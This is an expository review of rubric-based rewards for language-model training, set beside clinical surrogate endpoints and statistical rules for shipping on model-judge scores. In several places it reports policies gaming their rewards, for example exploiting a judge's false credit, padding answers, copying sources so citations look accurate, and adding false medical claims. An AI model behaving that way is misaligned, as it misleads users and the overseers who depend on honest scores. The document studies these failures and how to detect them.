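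The researchers measured rubric quality on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The unrepaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time. Repair raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew, going from 4.4 criteria on average to 4.7 on one group of tests, so most of the gain came from sharper criteria. Sharper criteria also help a weak judge, because the judge needs to know less when a criterion states the correct fact. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, accuracy on that group of tests rose from 63.4% to 71.5%.

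Repaired rubrics also improved training results, but the gains were smaller. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 everyday questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9 across five qualities before training, 29.6 after training with the unrepaired rubrics and 32.2 with the repaired ones. Its communication quality rose from 52.7 to 56.3, whereas communication quality fell in the *InfiMed-ORBIT* run. But GPT-4.1 graded these tests and GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge, so the two may share biases. These are also final scores, so we can't tell from them whether repaired rubrics delay the late decline.

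By default, the repair loop uses the same model to write the attacks, confirm the faults and make the repairs, so a medical error that this model fails to detect would pass through every round.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Even a careful search before training will miss habits that the policy picks up later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, the policy writes eight answers to a question, and an earlier version of it writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and the judge scores the policy's answers on these and the human-written ones.

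In one example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the answers with each other reveals the padding, which the rubric score doesn't reflect.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric, then the error in the direction of training is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this maximum. The argument covers only criteria that really belong to good answers, and in this method o3-mini decides which ones do.

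On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, the 7-billion-parameter policy won 30.0% of comparisons before rubric training. Training on the human-written rubrics raised this to 46.4%, and adding criteria during training raised it to 55.0%. After correcting for answer length, these win rates are 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. Length therefore accounts for all of the gain from the human-written rubrics and most of the further gain from the new criteria. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

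*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for most questions from search results, so the criteria can include facts that models haven't memorised. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and searches and proposes more criteria. Some reward useful information that the policy has found, and others penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The software then discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that separate them most.

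Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. Evolving the rubrics contributed only a small part of this gain. A version trained with only the initial rubrics finished up to 2 points lower, though the gap grew during training. Both versions beat random rewards, a control that matters for Qwen models. Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3, versus 59.6 with the GPT models, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger judge.

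*Rubric Dropout* suggests that keeping the criteria that separate answers most is a mistake. Giving such criteria more weight lowered the gold score in its medical run from 28.2 to 27.0, perhaps because answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit. But that experiment reweighted a fixed rubric, while *DR Tulu* keeps adding criteria, including some aimed at new tricks. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether adding criteria would prevent the drop.

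### Charging for length

Since rubric training tends to produce longer answers, a developer can also charge for length directly. OpenAI did this in scoring HealthBench Professional, its test on conversations that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The conversations cover consultations on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each one. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model tested on it, gives the length adjustment as:

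adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

On a 0-to-1 scale, the length penalty leaves a 2,000-character answer's score unchanged and lowers a 5,000-character answer's score by 0.088. For HealthBench-Hard, the same report uses a rate of 0.0000784 per character, which would lower the longer answer's score by 0.235. Taken literally, the formula also raises the scores of answers under 2,000 characters, whereas *MDIA* describes a penalty only on characters beyond that point.

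The length penalty is large enough to change which answers score best. In tests of the diagnostic system that *MDIA* describes, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters had an average rubric score of 0.71, and answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters had 0.68. Subtracting the penalty at the middle of each range leaves about 0.64 and 0.67, so the shorter answers score higher. The developers told the system to write less, and its average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The penalty is meant to encourage this kind of change, but it also made length one more thing to optimise for the test. Answers under 2,000 characters scored only 0.47, because they tended to leave out things the rubrics required.

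OpenAI's length adjustment applies to a test, but a developer could put the same penalty into a training reward. The medical run in which Mahmoud and colleagues saw answers grow by about 3,700 characters gives a rough idea of the effect. The policy's gain in criteria met was worth about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for the extra length would have been 0.11 at the HealthBench Professional rate and 0.29 at the HealthBench-Hard rate. The longer answers would still have earned a slightly higher reward at the lower rate but a clearly lower one at the higher rate, so the result depends on the rate chosen.

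A length penalty lowers the reward equally for a useful sentence and a false one, and it doesn't apply to short wrong answers. Penalties for specific harms are more precise, but the policy learns from them only when some of its answers commit those harms. In Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench runs, the policy already avoided most of what the negative criteria described. This is a reason to write penalties during training, once the policy's faults have appeared.

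### Agreement with a better proxy

The remedies differ in the fault they address, but the checks on them are much alike.

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | The judge's false credit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with rubrics not used in training |
| Self-distillation | The judge's errors | GPT-5.4 with rubrics |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria, found before training | Labelled pairs of answers, and GPT-4.1 |
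| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Missing criteria, found during training | Model judges, human-written rubrics, and some exact answers |
| DR Tulu | Missing criteria, found during training | Model judges with human-written or human-checked rubrics, and some known short answers |
| Length adjustment | Padding that the rubric does not penalise | Nothing separate, since it changes the test itself |

Most of these checks replace the training proxy with a better one, either a stronger model or a more careful rubric. A gain then shows closer agreement with that proxy. A bias that both judges share could be mistaken for improvement, as with the planted self-praise on Arena-Hard.

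Checking a policy with a second, more accurate model judge helps if that judge makes different mistakes from the training judge. Suppose that, out of 1,000 criteria that a set of answers fails to meet, the training judge wrongly credits 100 and the checking judge wrongly credits 50. If their errors are unrelated, the checking judge will repeat only about 5 of the training judge's 100 mistakes, and a policy that learns to exploit those mistakes will keep only about 5% of its false credit on the check. But if 40 of the checking judge's 50 mistakes are also the training judge's, the policy will keep 40% of its false credit, and the check will count it as improvement. The checking judge is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much false credit it will catch.

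To support the reply, researchers would have to measure that overlap by having experts mark the trained policy's answers, then counting how often the checking judge also gives credit where the training judge wrongly gave it. The answers have to come from the trained policy because training moves the policy toward answers that the training judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts, but on answers from older models.

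It would also help to test models on questions outside the training set that have exact answers. *DR Tulu* has the best example. Its model had practised short questions earlier, while learning to imitate GPT-5's searches and answers, but its reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers. During that stage, its average accuracy on three sets of short questions with known answers rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, mostly because of one set. This before-and-after comparison supports training on rubrics in general but does not isolate the benefit of revising them. For the medical policies, the closest equivalent would be having clinicians compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them and, eventually, measuring patient outcomes.

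## What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Clinical trials, like the tasks where rubrics serve as training rewards, have outcomes that come slowly, because a stroke or a death may be years away. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes such as survival also depend on many things besides the treatment, which makes the expected treatment effect in a trial smaller.

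Researchers often measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure, cholesterol or the size of a tumour. This substitute measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, and using one can make a trial much smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial testing whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Counting only symptomatic disease or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men. Counting cancers found by biopsy cut the number to about a third of that.

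### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are almost four times as likely to die of heart complications, according to Fleming and DeMets. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic irregular heartbeats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

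The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients with few or no symptoms. As the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) describes, they had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats.

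The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

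The investigators continued with moricizine and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious irregular heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets report that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

Watching for side effects would probably not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people.

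The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often applied it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Likewise, a surrogate that succeeds with one kind of patient may not succeed with another.

### Why correlation across patients is not enough

The extra heartbeats did predict death, so it was reasonable to expect that removing them would help. But that expectation can fail if, to take a hypothetical case, a drug suppresses extra beats in most patients but also adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

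| Group | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | Deaths among patients with many | Share of patients with few | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 2% | 8% | 20% | 6.8% |
| Drug | 8% | 14% | 90% | 8.6% |

Among both treated and untreated patients, those with few extra beats die less often than those with many. A researcher looking only at untreated patients would predict that the drug cuts deaths from 6.8% to 2.6%, because it moves so many people into the low-risk group. Instead, deaths rise to 8.6%. As Fleming and DeMets point out, a measure that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it.

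*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment has no effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment has no effect on the true outcome. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) breaks Prentice's approach into four conditions. In these conditions, Z is the treatment a patient gets, S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome, and f(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate.

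1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The made-up drug meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. Among patients with few extra beats, 2% die without the drug and 8% die with it, so the risk of death still depends on treatment once the surrogate is known. Prentice's own criteria correspond to the last two conditions. He applied them to the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then.

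These conditions are hard to use. The second requires clear evidence that the treatment changes the outcome, and a researcher who has that evidence no longer needs a surrogate. The fourth requires showing that a difference is absent, but a trial that finds no clear difference may simply be too small. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed calculating the share of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate. But when Buyse and colleagues did this for two ovarian cancer trials, they got 134%, which is impossible for a true share.

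Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because in one large trial blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

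### Four ways a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a treatment's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on patients. The table gives one of their examples of each.

| What goes wrong | Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate accompanies the disease but isn't part of what harms patients | Finasteride to prevent prostate cancer | Could reduce cancers found by biopsy | Could leave symptoms and deaths unchanged, if it prevents only cancers that would never have caused trouble |
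| The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one the surrogate measures | Early zidovudine for HIV infection | Slowed the loss of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys | 175 patients fell ill or died, against 171 with delayed treatment |
| The treatment helps in a way the surrogate doesn't register | Interferon gamma for an immune disorder in children | No detectable change in how well immune cells kill bacteria | 70% fewer serious infections |
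| The treatment has an effect of its own, separate from the disease | Sodium fluoride for thinning bones | Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 with placebo |

Fleming and DeMets say they can only speculate about why a given surrogate failed, and one treatment can go wrong in several ways. The finasteride row describes a risk they foresaw while the trial was under way, not a result. The interferon row shows that surrogates can also hide a benefit. The researchers first planned a trial too short to count infections, which would have missed a very effective treatment.

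In their view, when a surrogate endpoint misleads, the usual cause is a separate effect of the treatment. For example, in a pooled analysis of 50 trials, cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%.

The HIV trials give a rough sensitivity and specificity for a surrogate, with each treatment corresponding to an answer being graded. The CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which the treatment delayed AIDS or death, a sensitivity of 88%. It also improved in 6 of the 8 trials in which the treatment didn't help, so its specificity was only 25%. It correctly indicated whether the treatment worked in 9 of 16 trials, and Fleming and DeMets compare accuracy of that order to a coin toss.

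### Measuring surrogacy across trials

Buyse and colleagues replaced the question of whether a surrogate is valid with two measurements of how good it is. The first compares patients. It is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome after removing differences due to the treatment and the trial. The second, trial-level surrogacy, compares treatment effects. For each trial i, the researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α, and its effect on the outcome, β:

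surrogate = average for trial i + αᵢ × treatment + error

outcome = average for trial i + βᵢ × treatment + error

They then check how well the αs predict the βs. In the simpler version of the method, this is

R²(trial) = (covariance of α and β)² ÷ (variance of α × variance of β)

A value of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the outcome can be predicted exactly from its effect on the surrogate, and a value of 0 means that the surrogate doesn't help with the prediction. One trial yields only one pair of α and β, and fitting a line through one point requires assuming where else the line passes. Buyse and colleagues therefore need many trials, or at least many hospitals within a trial.

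They tried the method on two diseases.

| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome | R² across patients | R² across trials or hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer grows or kills | Survival | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Age-related macular degeneration, a loss of central vision | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 12 months | 0.48 | 0.69 |

They judged the ovarian surrogate good enough to replace survival, though it would save little time because most patients died within a year after their cancer progressed. They rejected the vision surrogate, even though it was the same test as the outcome, given six months earlier.

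The 0.94 comes from only four trials, all comparing the same two drug combinations, and most of the data points are single hospitals. It shows that the surrogate worked for those treatments, but it is weak evidence about a drug that acts in a different way. In his slides *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski calls applying such a model to a new mechanism "a leap of faith" that needs a biological argument as well as a statistical one. He recommends trials of several classes of treatment.

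He also warns that α and β can be correlated in small trials for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Both are estimated from the same patients, so chance differences in who enrolls can raise both. In ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer, his correction for this changed R² only from 0.93 to 0.98. The fitted line predicts that a drug that cuts the rate of progression by 30% will cut the death rate by about 25%.

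An R² is hard to turn into a decision because it is unclear whether, for example, 0.7 is high enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome after allowing for the margin of error. Suppose past trials suggest that each point gained on a surrogate brings 0.8 points on the outcome, with a margin of error of 8 points either way. A drug that gains 6 points on the surrogate has a predicted benefit of 4.8 points, so the true benefit could well be zero or negative. The threshold is 10 points, where the predicted benefit of 8 equals the margin. A poor surrogate has a wide margin and so a high threshold, which may be more than any real drug achieves.

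### Surrogates that held up, and drugs that did not

Some surrogates have predicted real outcomes well. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable guide to the benefits of low-dose diuretics, pills that make the body shed salt and water, because trials found that they prevented strokes and heart attacks as well as lowering blood pressure. They did not extend this judgment to newer drugs such as calcium channel blockers, which doctors were already prescribing widely for high blood pressure. The case for cholesterol as a surrogate also grew stronger after a trial in which simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

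The best-known successful surrogate is viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets doubted its value as a surrogate because the new drugs lowered it sharply but only briefly. Doctors now rely on it to tell whether treatment is working, and drug combinations that keep the virus suppressed for years also keep patients alive. The size of a drug's effect on a surrogate matters, and so does how long the effect lasts.

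Cancer drugs have a more mixed record. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. According to *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026), the FDA has withdrawn accelerated approval from 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and from nine drugs for other diseases. Between 2023 and 2025, the FDA drafted stricter guidance saying it expects the confirming trial to be under way when it grants approval.

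Turning the count of withdrawals into a failure rate would require the number of approvals, and the count leaves out drugs whose confirmatory trials are unfinished. The jump in withdrawals since 2020 might also partly reflect a stricter regulator. But *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses from 2015 and 2024 to support the claim that many accelerated approvals never become full ones.

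Tumour shrinkage can be a poor surrogate for survival even when the difference between treatments is large. In trials of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, adding leucovorin to fluorouracil raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank from 11% to 23%. Survival was almost unchanged, with a relative risk of 0.97. Fleming and DeMets suggest that most tumours shrank only partly, that many soon grew again, and that the treatment's toxicity may have killed some patients.

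### AI predictions as surrogates in trials

Dean and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers have begun to use AI predictions as surrogates. In one of their examples, researchers train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then record treated patients before and after treatment and run the model on both recordings. If the recordings are two years apart and the researchers want to predict heart failure five years after the second, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second. The difference between the predictions is the estimated effect of the treatment, calculated before anyone knows which patients will develop heart failure.

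A model can predict heart failure very accurately and still be a bad surrogate. The estimate of a treatment's effect is correct only if six assumptions hold and the model is perfect. One assumption is that recordings like those of treated patients could also occur among the untreated patients the model learned from. Researchers can check this by comparing the two sets of recordings. Another is that a given recording means the same risk whether or not the patient was treated, which is close to Prentice's fourth condition. Researchers cannot check this without the outcomes that the method is meant to spare them waiting for. If the treatment damages the heart in a way the recording doesn't show, the prediction won't reflect it.

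The risk is smaller where AI only automates an existing measurement. The FDA has accepted AIM-MASH, a system that grades biopsies for a form of fatty liver disease, for use in trials. An accurate system can replace the pathologist's reading, but it doesn't make the biopsy a better guide to how patients will fare. For other uses, Dean and colleagues propose correcting the AI's predictions with a small number of observed outcomes.

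### Rubric scores compared with surrogates

Like researchers who use surrogates, developers who train on rubric scores replace a late outcome with an early measurement of something that plausibly leads to it. For example, a rubric might reward a response that tells a man with chest tightness he needs assessment today. Reading that makes him more likely to go, and a cardiologist may then find the narrowed artery before it causes a heart attack.

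All four ways a surrogate can fail have parallels in rubric training. A warm tone may be common in good answers without making them good. A policy can learn to name every warning sign in a rubric while its explanations remain too confusing to follow. Useful advice that the physician didn't think of earns no reward, much as interferon's benefit did not show in the children's immune cells. Training can also have a separate effect of its own, as the heart drugs did. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, it made the answers more complete, as intended, but also added false claims.

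The comparison is weaker in other respects, and most of the differences count against rubric scores. A trial measures a surrogate such as blood pressure in the patient after treatment, while a judge scores advice before anyone has read it, which is more like grading the prescription. Whether the man went to hospital that day would be a closer equivalent to a surrogate endpoint, and a developer could sometimes find that out within a week.

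A drug is also a fixed molecule by the time of a large trial. Companies pick the most promising candidates by their effect on surrogates, and Fleming and DeMets recommend surrogates for this early screening, but choosing among a few candidates is a mild form of selection. In the arrhythmia trial, doctors chose from three drugs. A single rubric-training run can score about a million answers, and every update is meant to raise the score. Prentice's fourth condition is especially hard to meet here because the treatment is itself a search for higher scores. After thousands of updates, an answer that scores 0.8 may differ in quality from an ordinary answer with the same score, as happened with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

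A developer can check only one of the assumptions Dean and colleagues make, and training also makes that assumption less plausible, because it can move the policy's answers away from those a learned judge was trained on.

Medicine can estimate trial-level surrogacy because many trials have recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. The same calculation is possible for language models if each change to a policy counts as a trial, but each one needs a measured outcome. The four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues could serve as such trials if the rating from judges without a rubric were treated as the outcome. The surrogate would then have pointed the wrong way in all four. But that rating also comes from models, and four runs are too few for a useful estimate.

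Rubrics do have the advantage that some criteria reward actions that trials have already tested against outcomes. In one large study of people with mildly raised blood pressure, a treatment programme that began with diuretics cut total deaths by 17%. A criterion that rewards recommending a diuretic to the woman of sixty can therefore draw on evidence about deaths. Doctors had no such evidence for the arrhythmia drugs when they began prescribing them. The diuretic evidence doesn't cover the rest of the answer, however.

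## Testing whether a better score predicts a better outcome

Medicine estimates trial-level surrogacy from many past trials, and companies with popular online products have similar records from A/B tests, which give a random share of users a new version and compare them with everyone else. Many companies now also have a model judge score each change before its test. They can then check whether the past changes that raised the score also raised the outcome.

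Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when such a log lets a company release a change based on its score alone, without an A/B test. The paper's main example is an AI agent that answers customers' support requests. A judge decides whether each sampled reply resolves the request correctly. The outcome is whether the problem stays solved for seven days, without a handover to a person or a second request.

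### Four kinds of validity

People who call a score valid can mean four different things.

| Kind of validity | What it compares | Question about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on outputs | The judge's verdict and a person's on the same reply | Do the judge and human reviewers agree that this reply is correct? |
| Ranking of models | Models' average scores and people's preferences among them | Do people prefer the model with the highest score? |
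| Link within one trial | Scores and outcomes for the same users | Does the new version help customers only through better-scoring replies? |
| Link across changes | Each change's effect on the score and its effect on the outcome | Did the changes that raised the score also raise the share of problems solved? |

Most checks on judges measure agreement on outputs, as when researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians'. A judge could pass that check perfectly and its score could still rise while outcomes get worse. For example, a change might make correct replies more common but three times as long, so that customers stop reading halfway and write in again. Even if the score ranks different models correctly, it may not rank two versions of the same agent correctly, because the gap between a strong and a weak model is usually much larger.

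Prentice described the link between score and outcome within one trial for clinical surrogates. A company using a model judge usually can't measure this link, because the judge scores replies to a fixed set of test requests, while the outcome comes from live customers. Even a perfect link within every trial would not guarantee that a change that raises the score also improves the outcome. Schultzberg proves this with an example in which the outcome depends on the treatment only through the score, but at a different rate for each change. One change might raise the score by 1 point, with each point adding 1 point to the outcome. Another might raise the score by 2 points, with each point subtracting half a point from the outcome. The first change raises the outcome by 1 point and the second lowers it by 1 point, even though the second raises the score more.

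A company deciding whether to release a change knows how it affects the score and wants to know how it will affect the outcome. It can predict the effect on the outcome only from how the two effects are related across different changes.

### The release rule

For a new change, the company measures the effect on the score, x. If the true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across changes, the prediction is

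predicted outcome effect = μ_Y + (C ÷ A) × (x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and on the outcome. C is the covariance of the two effects, which measures how much they move together. A is the variance of the score effects plus the variance of the measurement error in x. A noisier score makes A larger, which moves the prediction closer to μ_Y.

The real outcome effect scatters around this prediction with variance

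v = variance of outcome effects − C² ÷ A

The company then chooses the largest risk it will accept that a released change does no good or does harm. It releases the change if

x ≥ μ_S + (z × √v − μ_Y) × A ÷ C

where z is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. Replacing z with −z gives a lower threshold, below which the company rejects the change because its chance of helping is at most 10%. Between the two thresholds, it runs an A/B test. The upper threshold adapts the surrogate threshold effect that Burzykowski and Buyse proposed for clinical trials.

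In the support example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. They raised the share of problems solved by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, and the measurement error in x has a standard deviation of 1 point. These values give C = 0.46 and A = 5, so each extra point of measured score predicts an outcome about 0.09 points higher.

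| Measured effect on the score | Predicted effect on problems solved | Chance of no benefit or harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Reject, here and below |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | Test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Release, here and above |
| +5 | +0.47 | 2% | Release |

A change that raises the score by one point still has a one-in-three chance of not helping customers. The rule releases about 14% of changes and rejects about 6%, which leaves 80% for A/B tests even though the link is fairly strong. A weaker link makes the rule stricter. The release threshold rises to 4.84 points if the squared correlation is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 if it is 0.9.

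These figures are calculated as if the company knew the averages and variances exactly. In practice it estimates them from its log, and Schultzberg simulated how this affects the error rate. With a target risk of 5% and 200 past changes, 3% of released changes were mistakes on average, but the rate exceeded 5% in 13% of the simulated logs. With 100 past changes, it exceeded 5% in 20% of them. Few developers have measured outcomes for 200 trained policies.

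### Noise that hides a real link

Past effects are also estimates, because each A/B test has a limited number of users and each score is based on a limited number of test cases. This noise makes a real link look weaker than it is. In the support example, the true variance of the score effects is 4 and noise adds 1, so 80% of the variance in the log is real. The true variance of the outcome effects is 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so only half is real. The true squared correlation of 0.6 therefore appears in the log as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which could lead a company to abandon a useful score.

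The company can correct for the noise by subtracting its variance, which it can calculate from the size of each experiment. The variances in the log are 5 and 0.18, and subtracting 1 and 0.09 recovers the true variances and the squared correlation of 0.6. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The errors can be correlated if the company scores the same conversations from which it measures the outcome. In one simulation, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated squared correlation to 0.98 when the true value was 0.6, and the share of mistaken releases rose from 5% to 12%, above the 10% limit.

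Estimates can also be misleading when the log contains only changes that passed an earlier check on the score. These changes have a narrower range of effects, so subtracting the usual amount of noise can remove too much variance. Schultzberg gives a case in which a true value of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

Pooling different kinds of change can make a score appear to predict the outcome even when it doesn't within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits on average lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points, and model upgrades raise both by 3, but within each kind the changes in score and outcome are unrelated. The squared correlation over the whole log can reach 0.81, although the score doesn't help identify the better of two prompt edits. Developers of rubric-trained policies face the same problem if they compare a trained policy with its untrained starting point and use the result to choose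 between two late versions.

### A judge that treats the new system differently

A judge's ordinary mistakes have a limited effect on the release rule. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity), at the same rates for the old and new agents. Every score effect then shrinks to 85% of its true size, but its direction and the squared correlation stay the same.

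The trouble starts when the judge is less accurate on one system's replies. Suppose the old agent answers 63% of requests correctly and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2 points, but the judge's sensitivity is 87% for the new agent's replies. Out of 10,000 replies from each, the counts would be:

| | Good replies | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 6,300 | 5,670 | 185 | 5,855 |
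| New agent | 6,500 | 5,655 | 175 | 5,830 |

The new agent appears to be 0.25 points worse. More test cases make the company more confident in the wrong answer, because they reduce chance variation but not the judge's bias. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the true gain is 1.6 points and the judge has the same 3-point weakness. With 1,000 test cases per agent, the new agent scores lower 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it would score lower about 99% of the time with 100,000 cases.

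Such a difference can arise because judges are known to favour text they wrote themselves. It can also arise from training on a judge's score, in which case the error usually favours the new system. If a policy has learned to write bad answers that the judge passes, the judge's specificity might be 95% for the old policy and 89% for the new one. A true fall from 65% to 64% correct would then look like a gain of 1.3 points.

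A company can correct the bias by having people label replies from both agents and estimating the judge's accuracy on each, but this takes many labels. With 500 good replies from each agent, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 4 points either way, more than the 3-point difference that reversed the result above. If the company knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

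*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, describes a model trained to predict from an assistant's answer whether the user would start a new session within six hours. The researchers compared its scores with engagement in seven-day live experiments. Of the first 90 comparisons, 22 involved an assistant from a more or less capable class of model than the one in use. In all 22, the scores showed a definite difference, but in the wrong direction.

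The team had already built a correction that combined the score with other facts, including whether the new model belonged to a higher, lower or equal class. The team set the formula before those experiments ran and applied it unchanged to 113 later comparisons.

| | Definite verdicts | Correct | No clear live effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 72 | 24 | 17 | 31 |
| Corrected score | 75 | 58 | 17 | 0 |

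All 31 reversals came from comparisons across classes. Within a class, the correction brought little improvement beyond what chance could explain, and just under 60% of definite verdicts were correct with or without it. So the error was consistent enough to correct, but Li and colleagues could correct it only because they had live results showing its direction. In a separate comparison, they tested five other evaluators that Meta used, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. None was right in more than about 45% of its definite verdicts, against 73% for the corrected score. Engagement is itself a doubtful goal, since a user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

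### Headlines, and what the judge was asked

Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, an American news site that tested several headlines for each article on random groups of readers. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

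Noise was modest, and the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. The release threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so the rule released no headlines and sent all of them to a live test. The company would have lost time but released no bad headlines.

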